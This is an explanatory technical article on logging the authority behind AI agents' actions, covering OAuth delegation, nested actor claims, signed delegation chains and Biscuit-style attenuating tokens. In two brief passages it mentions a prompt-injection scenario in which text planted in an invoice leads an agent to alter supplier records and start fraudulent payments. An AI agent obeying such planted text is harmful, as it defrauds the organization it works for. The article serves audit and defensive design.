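# Recording who authorized an AI agent's actions: principals, permissions, approvals and delegation chains

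## What a log must establish about authority

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose steps toward a goal and then carries them out through other systems, for example by reading files, querying databases, sending messages or making payments. Most of those systems keep a log, a dated list of the requests they received and the outcome of each. An auditor or fraud investigator who reads the log often wants to know who authorized an action. When a person signs in and presses "pay", a simple log is enough because the same person decided, acted and owned the login. With an agent, those roles may be divided among several people and programs. A clerk may set the task and a manager may approve one step of it, while a second piece of software that neither of them knows about makes the payment.

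A reader of the log then has four questions:

- For whom did the agent act? That party is the *principal*, the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts.
- What did the agent have permission to do at the moment when it acted?
- Which person, if any, approved the step or overrode it?
- How did authority get from the principal to the *actor*, the software or person that performed the action?

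Standards bodies are asking close variants of these questions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), seeks public comment on how to handle "on behalf of" delegation, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to bind an agent's identity to a human's when a human must approve, and how to tie an action to human authorization so that nobody can later deny it. The project's page at the NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity center, is titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the page's current term for AI) and lists a summary of the replies but no practice guide yet.

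*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry consortium, requires organizations to be able to reconstruct which agents existed, what they could do, what delegations they held and what they did. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two coalitions want records that separate human intent from agent execution.

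An AI agent has no legal personhood, as *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out, so any authority it has must come from a person or organization with legal standing. If a log traces that authority only as far as a program, it doesn't identify anyone who can be held responsible.

### Tokens, scopes and signatures

Much of the vocabulary comes from OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens where you choose whether to let an app see your photos or calendar on another site. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) begins with the practice that OAuth was meant to replace, in which the user gave the app her password. The app could then do nearly everything she could, for as long as the password lasted, and she couldn't cut off one app without cutting off all of them.

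Hardt illustrates the alternative with a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She signs in at an *authorization server*, which the photo site trusts, and agrees to give the printing service access. Her authorization, with its limits and duration, is a *grant*. The authorization server checks the grant and issues the printing service an *access token*, a credential that is usually short-lived. The printing service presents the token to the photo site, here the *resource server*, which carries out or refuses the request. The printing service never receives her password. The token contains one or more *scopes*, labels such as "photos:read" that specify what the printing service may do. Each service defines the meaning of its own scopes.

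A token can be a reference number that the resource server uses to look up the authorization, or it can contain the authorization itself as data with a digital signature. The authorization server creates the signature by running the data and a secret key through a mathematical function. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the data, and the check fails if even one character has changed. The resource server can therefore verify a signed token without calling the authorization server.

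A valid signature establishes that the holder of the key vouched for the text and that the text arrived intact. It does not establish whether the text was true when signed, whether it is still true, or who is presenting the token. Many tokens are bearer tokens, and NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, warns that any person or program that obtains one can use it.

### Alice, Ben and two payments

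Suppose that a company, Acme, runs its own authorization server, and that its bank accepts the tokens which that server issues. The bank is the resource server for payments. One morning goes as follows:

- 10:00: Alice, a clerk at Acme, lets a finance agent read invoices and pay up to €5,000 in total until 11:00.
- 10:05: The finance agent hands payment to a *subagent*, an agent that another agent calls instead of a person.
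- 10:12: Alice's manager, Ben, approves a payment of €2,600.
- 10:13: The subagent makes that payment.
- 10:20: Alice revokes the authority to pay.
- 10:22: The subagent pays another €1,000, with a token that has not expired.

At 10:05, under OAuth, the authorization server receives the finance agent's token and issues a different one for the subagent. This is called a *token exchange*. The new token should permit payments but not access to the invoices, which the subagent doesn't need. Narrowing authority when passing it on is called *attenuation*, and the Coalition for Secure AI recommends it at every transfer.

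Ben's approval is a check on one step. It adds no authority in this example, because the €2,600 was already within what Alice had allowed. No token has to change because of it, and the bank receives no information about Ben unless somebody arranges for that.

The revocation is the only problem with the second payment. The two payments total €3,600, well under the limit, and the second was made at 10:22, well before 11:00. If the token is self-contained, the bank checks the signature and the expiry time, finds both valid, and sends the money.

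(Alice is herself acting for Acme, whose money it is. The chain could start further back, with whoever gave her the right to pay invoices. It starts with her here because she made the grant.)

### The line in the bank's log

What the bank can write down depends on the credential that arrives with the request. Here is the 10:13 payment under four common arrangements, assuming that the bank copies the useful fields of each credential into its log:

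```
Alice's own session
10:13 user=alice@acme action=pay amount=EUR2600 result=ok

Shared API key
10:13 key=acme-07 action=pay amount=EUR2600 result=ok

The agent's own service account
10:13 client=acme-finance-agent scope=payments
      action=pay amount=EUR2600 result=ok

Delegated token naming both parties
10:13 subject=alice@acme actor=acme-payment-subagent
      scope=payments expires=11:00
      action=pay amount=EUR2600 result=ok
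```

In the first case, the software works inside Alice's logged-in session. In the second, several Acme programs share one API key, a fixed string that a service accepts from whoever sends it. In the third, the subagent uses the finance agent's service account, which is a login that belongs to a program.

| Credential | For whom? | With what permission? | Who approved? | How did authority arrive? |
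|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's own session | Alice, with no sign that anything acted for her | Not answered; her €5,000 limit is absent | Not answered | Not answered |
| Shared API key | Acme, but no person | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered |
| Service account | Acme, but no person | The agent's standing permission, not Alice's grant | Not answered | Not answered |
| Delegated token | Alice | In part: payments until 11:00, without the €5,000 total | Not answered | In part: Alice and the subagent, without the finance agent |

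Ben does not appear in any line. If the credential still worked, the 10:22 payment would produce the same line as the 10:13 payment in all four cases, except for the time and amount.

### Why impersonation loses the actor

The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) distinguishes two ways of acting for someone, impersonation and delegation. When A impersonates B, whoever receives the token cannot tell A from B within the rights that the token confers. Under delegation, A keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that A is acting as B's representative.

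The program's name can be lost when it requests a token. A program that requests an exchange must send a token for the party it will act for, but sending one for itself is optional. If it sends only Alice's, the authorization server issues a token that names only Alice, and the bank has no second name to log. Even if the program sends both, whether the new token includes both names depends on the authorization server's policy. The server may well have information showing that a program made the request, but the standard doesn't require anyone to pass it on to the bank.

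Jones and colleagues allow for impersonation limited in scope or time, or even to a single use. A token that permitted one payment of €2,600 and named only Alice would be a quite safe credential, but the log would still be wrong about who acted.

Lending an agent one's own login is a crude version of the same thing, with none of those limits. NIST describes it as common for people to give agents their personal and work credentials, and for agents to run under the user's account on her own computer. Suppose Alice withdrew permission at 10:20 and the bank recorded a payment by Alice at 10:22. She now has to prove that she didn't make it. The log is just as bad for Acme, because a dishonest clerk could make a payment herself and blame the agent, and the log line would look the same. Alice also can't easily revoke the agent's access, because it has no separate credential to withdraw and she would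 have to end her own session. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that services often log an agent's calls no differently from the user's own.

### Why a service account loses the principal

A service account creates the opposite problem, because the log identifies the program but not the person who set the task. In OAuth's client credentials grant, a program authenticates as itself. Hardt intends this grant for programs that act on their own behalf, or under an arrangement made in advance with the authorization server. The request contains nothing from Alice, so the authorization server has no principal to put in the token. The log entry would be the same if another clerk had set the task, or if nobody had.

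An agent can use its own rights for a job that has no individual behind it, such as a nightly reconciliation of accounts that Acme has set up once for the whole company. The Coalition for Secure AI wants every agent to have its own rights as well as rights it exercises for others, with the two kept separate. If an agent uses its own rights to make a payment for Alice, a reader of the log cannot compare the payment with what she allowed.

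SC Media, a security trade publication, illustrates the difference with two sample entries. One records only that a service account called an accounts interface. The other records the agent, the person it was acting for, the operation and the account number. Acme might be able to recover Alice's name from the finance agent's own records, if those were kept and their clocks agree with the bank's. This would be a nuisance for the two payments made that morning, but with thousands of overlapping tasks Acme would have to guess which records matched.

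A log can't identify either party from a shared API key, because the key doesn't prove identity. The key also typically gives whoever holds it access to the whole service, and replacing it after an incident cuts off every other program that uses it. In one of the Coalition for Secure AI's failure scenarios, which is close to Acme's case, an attacker plants instructions in text that an invoice agent reads. The agent then alters supplier records and starts fraudulent payments, all under a shared technical account. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey figure that, if accurate, means 45.6% of organizations run their agents on shared keys.

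### What the delegated token still leaves out

The delegated token is clearly the best of the four because a reader can see at once that Alice was the principal and the subagent was the actor. The act claim, which names the actor, can also hold earlier actors. South argues that such credentials let a service record unambiguously who authorized an action and which agent performed it. That seems right at 10:13 but not at 10:22, when the line still names Alice as the source of an authority she withdrew two minutes earlier.

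This follows from how token exchange works. Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the input and output tokens. Some deployments pass revocations along, but the protocol generally does not. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that revoking a delegation invalidate everything downstream of it, which requires a central revocation service or a system of notices between servers. A reference-number token could also have stopped the second payment, because the bank would have had to look it up, but this approach requires a query for each request.

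A smaller difficulty is that a scope like "payments" names a kind of operation and cannot express the €5,000 limit on total spending. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows structured limits instead of bare labels, so the token could include the figure. Even then, a single log line cannot show that the agent stayed within the total. Someone has to add up the payments, including any that other subagents made under the same grant.

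The missing facts did exist at 10:22, but at Acme: in Ben's approval, in Alice's original instruction, in the authorization server's note of the revocation. The main views differ over where such facts should go and who should see them, and several of them can be combined:

- The access token should carry the *delegation chain*, the ordered list of parties through which authority passed, so that the resource server receives it with the request.
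- Each party that hands authority on should sign a statement of what it handed on, so that a reader can check every transfer (or *hop*) without relying on one authorization server's word.
- Audit records should stand apart from credentials, with a shared *trace identifier* to join the entries that different systems made about the same task.
- The log should preserve what people actually agreed to, in a *consent record* for Alice's grant and an *approval record* for Ben's decision, because a token holds only the permission that resulted.
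- Systems should record and disclose no more than each recipient needs, since a full chain sent to every service exposes people and business relationships that are none of its concern.

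## Recording the chain in the access token

Acme's authorization server is well placed to record each transfer of authority. It issued the first token after Alice agreed, and it had to check the finance agent's token before issuing the subagent's at 10:05. The server therefore has all the names at each transfer, and adding them to a token it is about to sign anyway takes very little extra work.

Putting the chain in the token also helps the bank. The chain arrives with the request, under a signature the bank already checks, so the bank can log it without access to Acme's systems. The bank's copy keeps the names even if Acme loses or edits its own records. No agent along the way can delete a name without breaking the signature.

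This works only for hops that go through the server. If the finance agent had given its own bearer token to the subagent, the server would not have recorded that hop, and the bank would have logged the finance agent as the actor.

The designs below come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body that maintains OAuth. Its working documents, called Internet-Drafts, lapse after six months unless their authors post a new revision. Individuals can submit drafts, and a working group may adopt one as its own. A draft that completes the process becomes an RFC. So far, only the token exchange standard has become one, as RFC 8693 in January 2020.

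### The exchange at 10:05

The signed tokens in these examples are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), whose named fields are called *claims*. Suppose that the finance agent calls the subagent and passes along the token that it has been using. Jones and colleagues illustrate a chain in the same way, with a service that receives a token from its caller and exchanges it for one suited to the next service. The finance agent's token might contain these claims:

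```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.acme.example",
  "aud": "https://internal.acme.example",
  "sub": "alice@acme",
  "scope": "invoices:read payments",
  "exp": 1790852400,
  "act": { "sub": "acme-finance-agent" },
  "may_act": { "sub": "acme-payment-subagent" }
}
```

The server named in `iss` issued this token for use at `aud`, until `exp`, which counts seconds from the start of 1970 and here means 11:00. The subject, `sub`, is Alice. The `act` claim names the finance agent as the current actor, and `may_act` names a party that is eligible to act for Alice next. The exchange then goes as follows:

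1. The subagent sends the authorization server this token as the *subject token*, which represents the party for whom the subagent wants to act. That party is Alice.
2. In the same request it sends an *actor token*, which represents the subagent itself. It also names the bank as the target and asks for the scope "payments".
3. The server validates both tokens and decides whether the subagent may act for Alice. It can consult `may_act` for this, or apply a policy of its own.
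4. The server issues a new token for use at the bank:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.acme.example",
  "aud": "https://api.bank.example",
  "sub": "alice@acme",
  "scope": "payments",
  "iat": 1790849100,
  "exp": 1790852400,
  "act": {
    "sub": "acme-payment-subagent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "acme-finance-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

(The finance agent could make the request instead, which would spare it from handing over a token that also covers the invoices.)

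The outermost `act` is always the current actor, and the most deeply nested one is the earliest. Alice is not in the nest at all, because she is the subject and not an actor. The bank can now write a better line than the one it had from a token with a single actor:

```
10:13 subject=alice@acme actor=acme-payment-subagent
      via=acme-finance-agent scope=payments expires=11:00
      action=pay amount=EUR2600 result=ok
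```

The bank never sees `may_act` in this example, because the claim was in the token that the subagent exchanged. If Acme keeps that token, the claim is decent evidence that someone had decided in advance that the subagent was eligible. If the server decided by its own policy, the evidence is the policy in force at the time, and Acme needs a dated copy of it.

A short expiry time could have stopped the payment at 10:22. In Jones and colleagues' worked example, the new token lasts for one minute. With a lifetime that short, the subagent would have needed a new exchange after Alice's revocation, and the authorization server could have refused it. However, nearly every payment would then require a call to that server.

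### What the earlier actors are good for

RFC 8693 requires services to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. It states that earlier actors "are informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions."

So the bank may turn down a payment because it distrusts the payment subagent, but not because it distrusts the finance agent nested one level down. Suppose Acme discovers at 10:15 that planted text in an invoice has taken over the finance agent. The nested name gives the bank no basis for stopping the subagent, so Acme has to revoke the subagent's token or wait for it to expire.

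An investigator can still use that name to identify the agent whose records to ask for next. The bank can also use it to find every payment that came through the finance agent, including those that other subagents made. If the payment subagent works for several agents at Acme, the nested name may be the only thing in the bank's log that distinguishes their payments.

When an informational field is wrong, nothing breaks. If a misconfigured server drops the finance agent's name during an exchange, the payment still goes through, and nobody notices until someone needs the name. RFC 8693 permits nested actors but, as Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, it has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the path over successive exchanges. They propose six profiles that differ partly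 in how much of the path a recipient sees. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, says that existing specifications don't represent actors consistently across different kinds of token. Even when the subagent just exchanges its token twice, say to narrow the scope, a server may nest one copy of its name inside another, and a reader could mistake one agent for two.

The `act` claim can also hold only facts that identify the actor, such as a name and the server that issued that name. An expiry time or a target service has no meaning inside it. The nested entry therefore shows that the finance agent was involved, but not when it passed on authority or what authority it had.

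### The hop from Alice to her first agent

The token exchange in the example started from a token that already named the finance agent. Ordinary OAuth does not guarantee that the starting token will name the agent, because Alice grants access to an application, which may run many agents under one identifier.

*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposes a fix for this first hop. The request that opens Alice's consent page includes a `requested_actor` parameter, which identifies the agent that needs her authority. After she agrees, the authorization server returns a short-lived code, which the application exchanges for a token. The agent must authenticate itself with an actor token during this exchange, so the server can check that it is the agent Alice approved. A resource server can also start the process by challenging a request, so that Alice is asked for consent when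 the agent needs access.

Senarath and Dissanayaka posted revision 02 of the proposal on 25 August 2025. It expired on 26 February 2026 and the IETF's tracker lists no successor, so the draft can no longer be cited as work in progress. The idea still seems right, because a delegation chain isn't much use to an auditor if its first link is vague.

### Inside one organization

The bank's log has the same problem on a smaller scale. A payment request may pass from the bank's public interface to a fraud check, then a ledger, then a service that notifies the customer. Each system keeps its own log and needs data identifying whom it is acting for.

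*Transaction tokens* are meant for this stretch. According to the abstract in the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*, they carry the user's identity, the identities of the programs involved and the authorization context through all the internal calls that an outside request triggers. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, describes them as short-lived signed JWTs that capture who started a transaction, for what purpose and with what parameters. The parameters are the most useful addition for the ledger. Alice's access token allows "payments", but a transaction token could hold the €2,600, so the ledger could log both the amount the bank accepted in the outside request and the amount it booked.

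These tokens stay inside one *trust domain*, roughly the set of systems that rely on the same authorization server. DeCock warns against sending them outside it because they contain details of the organization's internal layout that outsiders should not have. A separate draft profile, revised twice in the summer of 2026, covers requests that must leave the domain. Under that profile, the authorization server reads the full transaction token, removes what the partner doesn't need, and issues a smaller credential for the partner's server. The partner never receives the rest, so an auditor needs logs from both sides to get a full record of the request.

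The transaction token draft is further along than most, because the OAuth working group has adopted it. The latest revision in the IETF listing is 08, dated 2 March 2026. That revision expired after six months, in early September, so anyone building on it should check for a newer one.

### Between Acme and the bank

So far the bank has accepted tokens straight from Acme's authorization server. A bank may well prefer to run its own server and accept only its own tokens. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe how the two servers can work together:

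1. The subagent asks Acme's server to exchange its token for a grant addressed to the bank's server.
2. Acme's server signs the grant and returns it. In the draft's example, the grant lasts for 60 seconds.
3. The subagent presents the grant to the bank's authorization server.
4. The bank's server checks the signature against a key that it has agreed to trust, and issues its own access token.
5. The subagent pays with that token.

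This helps with revocation. The draft advises the bank's server against issuing refresh tokens, which would let the subagent keep renewing its access without going back to Acme. Once the grant and the bank's token have both expired, the subagent needs a new grant, which Acme's server can refuse to issue.

However, the record may change as it passes between the servers, because either one can add, alter or remove claims. Schwenkschuster and colleagues call this step *claims transcription*. Acme knows Alice by her work address and the bank may know her by a customer number, so one of the servers has to translate. A server may also withhold claims that the other side shouldn't see. In the draft's example, a financial institution tells a payment gateway the customer's transaction limit but not the type of account.

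The draft does not define the format of transcribed claims. The bank's server must refuse the request if it cannot identify the subject, so any token it issues will identify Alice, possibly under a different name. The draft has no such rule for actors, so the finance agent's name could be in the subagent's token at Acme but missing from the token that the bank logs, without either server violating the specification. Two companies that want to preserve the actors' names have to agree on it between themselves.

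Of the proposals here, this one is closest to being a standard. DeCock reports that the IETF's steering group has approved it, and revision 17, dated 19 July 2026, is in the queue for publication as an RFC. The working group's write-up for the draft by Schwenkschuster and colleagues lists implementations in Keycloak, Okta and Auth0, others at Ping Identity that use existing features, and some basic building blocks at WSO2. These share a way of moving a token between domains, but not a common record of the chain.

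### A signed record for each hop

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, want to fill that space with a new claim called `delegation_chain`. The authors are Dapeng Liu and Hongru Zhu of Alibaba, Suresh Krishnan of Cisco and Aaron Parecki of Okta, who is also an author of the identity chaining draft. They see three gaps in `act`:

- It names the actors but does not record the limits on authority at each hop, so the bank sees only the final scope and cannot check whether anyone widened it on the way.
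- The authorization server writes it alone, and the agent that handed on authority leaves no evidence of its own that it did so.
- It comes with no way to pause a delegation and ask the user, who may not know that one agent is about to bring in another.

The new claim sits beside `act` in the same token. It is a list of records, newest first, with one record for each hop from agent to agent. In Acme's case there is one such hop:

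```json
"act": { "sub": "wit://payment-subagent.acme.example/b2f..." },
"delegation_chain": [
  {
    "delegator_id": "wit://finance-agent.acme.example/a1c...",
    "delegatee_id": "wit://payment-subagent.acme.example/b2f...",
    "delegation_timestamp": 1790849100,
    "scope": "payments",
    "delegated_policy": { "type": "rego", "content": "..." },
    "operation_summary": "Pay supplier invoices",
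    "root_evidence_ref": "acme-consent-0417",
    "delegator_signature": "...",
    "as_signature": "..."
  }
]
```

| Field | Status in the draft | What a reader of the bank's log learns |
|---|---|---|
| `delegator_id` | Required | The finance agent handed on authority |
| `delegatee_id` | Required | The payment subagent received it |
| `delegation_timestamp` | Required | The hop took place at 10:05 |
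| `scope` | Optional | The labels that went with this hop |
| `delegated_policy` | Optional | Finer limits, in a form that software can apply |
| `operation_summary` | Optional | What the task was, in plain words |
| `root_evidence_ref` | Conditional | Where to find the record of Alice's original consent |
| `as_signature` | Required | The authorization server vouches for this record |
| `delegator_signature` | Recommended | The finance agent vouches for it too |

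Each of the two names is an address that leads to that agent's public key, which a reader can use to check the agent's signature. The timestamp must fall within the lifetime of the delegator's token and be no later than when the server issued the new token. Both signatures cover every other field in the record.

The policy field can hold a rule in a language for writing permissions, such as Rego. A rule could cap each payment at €5,000, but Alice's limit applies to the total. The record has no place for Ben, because his approval was not a hop in the delegation chain.

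The subagent's name appears twice, as the `delegatee_id` in the newest record and as the `sub` inside `act`, and the two must match. Without that rule, a token could name one agent as the current actor while the history ended with another, and the bank couldn't tell which one was acting.

Alice's place in the chain is less clear. Liu and colleagues define a delegator as an agent and put no chain in the user's first token, so her grant to the finance agent should have no record of its own. But a later passage on attacks counts a record for the hop from the user to the first agent. The first reading seems to be the intended one. On that reading, the chain is linked to Alice only through the token's subject and `root_evidence_ref`, and the signatures in the record don't cover the subject. If a deployment leaves out the reference, the finance agent's signature confirms that it gave the subagent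 payment authority at 10:05, but not on whose behalf.

### How much of the gaps it fills

In what Liu and colleagues call typical deployments, ordinary scopes govern the delegation and the policy field is absent. Their minimal record contains the two names, the time, a summary and the authorization server's signature. It also lacks the `scope` field, so the bank again sees only the final scope. The bank is supposed to check that authority narrowed at each hop, but it has nothing to compare the final scope with. The first gap therefore remains unless Acme chooses to fill in optional fields.

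Even when they are filled in, no program can decide in every case whether one policy is stricter than another if the policies are written in a language as expressive as Rego. The draft lets the bank rely on the authorization server's signature as evidence that the server made the comparison. This is a reasonable compromise, but it means the bank must again trust the server on this point.

The second gap has a more basic problem because the draft adds no parameter to the exchange request in which the delegating agent could send its signature. The only parameter it adds is for the receiving agent's name. Acme and its software supplier could invent a parameter for the signature, but another supplier would invent a different one.

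The draft's rule for checking that the chain is continuous is also wrong. In the draft's longer example, agent B passes authority to agent C in the newest record, and A passes it to B in the one before. A reader should compare the giver in the newer record with the recipient in the older one, which are both B. Under the draft's rule, the reader instead compares the recipient in the newer record (C) with the giver in the older one (A), so a bank that followed the rule exactly would reject the draft's own example. The error is easy to correct, but it appears again in the implementers' checklist, which suggests that nobody had yet tested the rule on the example.

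RFC 8693 treats the earlier actors in the chain as informational only, but under the draft the whole chain is invalid if any agent's identifier has been revoked or its key has expired. Acme could therefore stop the subagent's payments at 10:15 by revoking the finance agent's identifier, provided that the bank checks the status of every agent, which the draft recommends but does not require. The rule could also make the field more reliable, since people will notice errors in a chain that can block a payment. But it could also block a legitimate payment because the key of an agent that finished its work an hour ago has expired.

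The draft requires that when Alice revokes her authorization, everything downstream becomes invalid, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends. The bank still has to learn of the revocation. If it neither queries the authorization server nor receives notices, the draft relies on short token lifetimes of 5 to 15 minutes. A 15-minute token issued at 10:05 would have expired at 10:20, preventing the second payment at 10:22. But if the subagent had renewed the token at 10:12, that payment would still have gone through.

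### Long chains, branches and borders

Liu and colleagues estimate that each record adds roughly 500 to 1,000 bytes. They recommend a default limit of five hops, which would add 2.5 to 5 kilobytes, and many web servers' intermediaries accept only about 8 kilobytes of headers in total. The token can be kept small by storing the chain at the authorization server and putting only a reference in the token. But this loses much of the benefit of recording the chain in the token, because the bank's log then holds only a pointer to a record at Acme. To have its own copy, the bank would have to fetch and save the chain when the payment happens.

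The draft also handles only linear chains. Suppose the finance agent splits the job between two subagents, and both delegate authority to a third, which makes the payment. The third subagent's authority came by two paths, but a single list can record only one. Liu and colleagues leave such diamond-shaped delegation to future extensions. The restriction matters because splitting up work and combining the results is a common reason for using several agents.

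The text gives two accounts of how signatures are handled when records pass from Acme to the bank. In one, the bank checks each record with the key of the authorization server that issued it. In the other, the receiving server re-signs the incoming records, so that one key verifies them all. The second is simpler for the bank's other systems, but the log would then hold the bank's own signature on a hop that took place at Acme. Any signature from the finance agent would still be evidence from Acme, but it would stay valid only if nobody changed the fields it covers. Replacing an agent's name with a pseudonym would invalidate it.

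An agent's signature also remains verifiable only while its public key is available. An auditor who opens the log three years later needs the key that the finance agent was using that morning. Readers following the draft would treat the signature as unverifiable if the agent's address no longer leads to a trusted key. Acme would have to keep old keys available for as long as it keeps the logs.

The Liu and colleagues draft is the work of four individuals, and the working group has not adopted it. Its only listed revision, 00, was posted on 7 June 2026 and expires on 8 December 2026. It also has many competitors. According to minutes from the IETF (2026), the OAuth contributor George Fletcher used an AI model to find drafts on agents and delegation, counted 32 within six months, and asked how the group was supposed to choose. However, a proposed new charter for the IETF working group lists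 delegation to automated agents, including agents that act across several organizations, as a subject for new standards.

Until one of those drafts settles the matter, a company can use nested `act` claims to record the names in order. Anything beyond the names depends on what its authorization server records. Liu and colleagues treat the authorization server as the single trust anchor when a deployment omits the delegating agent's signature, and a compromised server could then forge a delegation that no agent made.

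## Having each delegator sign the authority it hands on

In the OAuth draft by Liu and colleagues, the delegating agent's signature is optional, so a compromised authorization server could forge a chain. The alternative is to require each party to sign the authority it hands on. Alice signs her grant to the finance agent, and the finance agent signs its transfer to the subagent. An intruder would then need both of their private keys to forge this chain.

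Signing also lets more people check the record. An auditor with the chain and the right public keys can check it without an account at Acme, even if Acme's servers are down. If Acme and the bank later argue over the €2,600 payment, an arbitrator can repeat the bank's check and get the same answer.

### Alice's own signature

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, begin with the person. Their framework, from January 2025, extends OpenID Connect, the addition to OAuth that tells a service who has signed in. An *OpenID Provider* handles the sign-in. Alice's grant then involves three tokens:

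- The user's ID token identifies Alice. The provider signs it, and it is the same token that everyday logins use.
- The agent-ID token identifies the finance agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
- The delegation token authorizes the agent to act for Alice, within a stated scope and until a stated time. Alice signs this one herself.

The delegation token refers to the other two, for example by including a hash of each, which is a short value computed from the token's text that changes if the text does. If someone swaps in another agent's ID token, the hash no longer matches. Any service that trusts the provider can check all three tokens. If services also get Alice's public key from the provider, a dishonest provider could substitute a key of its own, so the design reduces the need to trust the provider but doesn't eliminate it.

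Alice also has to sign something precise. South and colleagues consider plain-language instructions too ambiguous to enforce on their own, so they suggest that a language model translate hers into structured rules about resources. Alice would review these rules before they take effect.

The minutes in W3C's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) describe an April demonstration of a similar step in working software, an extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which is a common way of connecting agents to tools. The presenter asked a shopping tool to buy a hammer. The tool blocked the call and returned a link to a consent page. His approval there created a delegation credential with an issuer, a delegate, scopes and a time limit, and the second attempt succeeded.

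Both designs mainly cover delegation from a user to an agent. At 10:05 the finance agent needs to pass on part of Alice's authority. Ideally, it could do so without contacting a server and would be unable to pass on more authority than it has.

### Limits that a holder can add but not remove

Google researchers and two university colleagues solved much of this problem for ordinary web services more than a decade ago. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, describe a token that its holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. The method uses a keyed hash, HMAC, which turns a key and a text into a short value. Nobody can compute the value without the key, or work backward from the value to the key. Suppose that the bank issues such a token, using a secret key K:

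```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 4417")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation = pay")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 5000")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time <= 11:00")
```

Each result is the key for the next line. The token contains all four texts but only the last value, s3. To add a limit, the finance agent computes s4 = HMAC(s3, "amount <= 3000") and gives the subagent the five texts and s4, keeping s3 to itself.

The subagent cannot remove the new limit, because it would need s3 and cannot recover it from s4. It also cannot raise the €5,000 in the third line, because it would need s1. It can add "amount <= 9000", but this has no effect because a payment must satisfy every limit in the token. The bank knows K, so it can recompute the whole column and compare the result with the value it received.

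Birgisson and colleagues call these limits *caveats*. A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service. For example, a token could require Acme's approval system to confirm a payment before the bank accepts it.

A Macaroon is weak evidence, though, because checking it requires K, and anyone with K can also forge it. If the bank produced a token in a dispute with Acme, it could have written the entire token itself. The token also doesn't show who added which caveat. Birgisson and colleagues concede that only the target service can verify the token, and they outline a variant that uses public keys.

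Biscuit, a later token format, uses public-key signatures throughout. A Biscuit token is a list of blocks, and each block includes a fresh public key along with its limits. The token also carries the private key that matches the newest of these. The finance agent adds a block as follows:

1. It generates a new pair of keys.
2. It writes its limits and the new public key into a block.
3. It signs the block with the private key that came with the token.
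4. It replaces that private key with the new one and sends the token on.

To remove the last block, the subagent would need the private key that the finance agent took out in step 4. The library's documentation, *Biscuit authentication and authorization token*, states that a holder can add a restricting block offline, but modifying or removing a block makes the signature check fail. Anyone checking the token starts from the issuer's public key and finds each later key in the block before it, so an auditor can verify the token without being able to forge one. The Eclipse Foundation maintains Biscuit as an open-source project and lists version 6.0.0, from June 2025, among its releases.

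The keys in these blocks are throwaway, however, so they prove that whoever held the token added a limit, but not that the finance agent did. To show who set a limit, Biscuit lets an outside party sign a block with its own long-lived key. In the source code of *biscuit-auth 6.0.0*, this signature also covers the previous block's signature, so nobody can move the signed block into a different token.

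### Alice's grant as a chain of blocks

*AIP* (Prakash, March 2026 preprint) builds an Agent Identity Protocol on top of Biscuit, adding names for the parties and rules about what each block must contain. An agent's name can be a web address that leads to its public key, which suits a long-lived agent, or the public key itself, which suits one that exists for a few minutes. AIP uses an ordinary signed JWT for a single hop and Biscuit blocks for longer chains.

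Alice's morning would produce roughly the following token. AIP counts money in whole US cents, treated here as euro cents, and the finance agent has chosen to pass on only €4,000 of the €5,000:

```
Block 0 (authority)              signed by Alice's system, 10:00
  identity:   aip:web:acme.example/alice
  delegate:   aip:web:acme.example/finance-agent
  scope:      invoices:read, payments
  budget:     500000
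  max_depth:  2
  expires:    11:00

Block 1 (delegation)             signed by the finance agent, 10:05
  delegator:  aip:web:acme.example/finance-agent
  delegatee:  aip:key:ed25519:z6Mk...
  scope:      payments
  budget:     400000
  context:    "Pay approved supplier invoices"
  expires:    11:00
```

Block 0 sets the outer limit of authority for the whole chain. Its `max_depth` is the number of delegation blocks that may follow, three by default. Every delegation block must name both parties and give the reason for the delegation in `context`, and a verifier must reject the token if that field is empty. A later block may narrow the scope, lower the budget or set an earlier expiry, but it may not loosen any of these limits.

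Suppose that the subagent wants a limit of €6,000. If it changes the figure in Block 0, the signature on that block no longer matches. If it leaves the old blocks alone and appends a new one, the verifier compares the new ceiling with the earlier ones:

```
Block 0   budget 500000
Block 1   budget 400000    400000 <= 500000    accepted
Block 2   budget 600000    600000 >  400000    token rejected
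```

The bank can do this without contacting Acme, once it has the public keys. This answers a complaint about OAuth's nested actors, which name each party in the chain but don't show whether authority narrowed from one to the next. But the check only compares each limit with the previous one. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that a model may have selected the scope, and cryptography cannot correct a bad choice.

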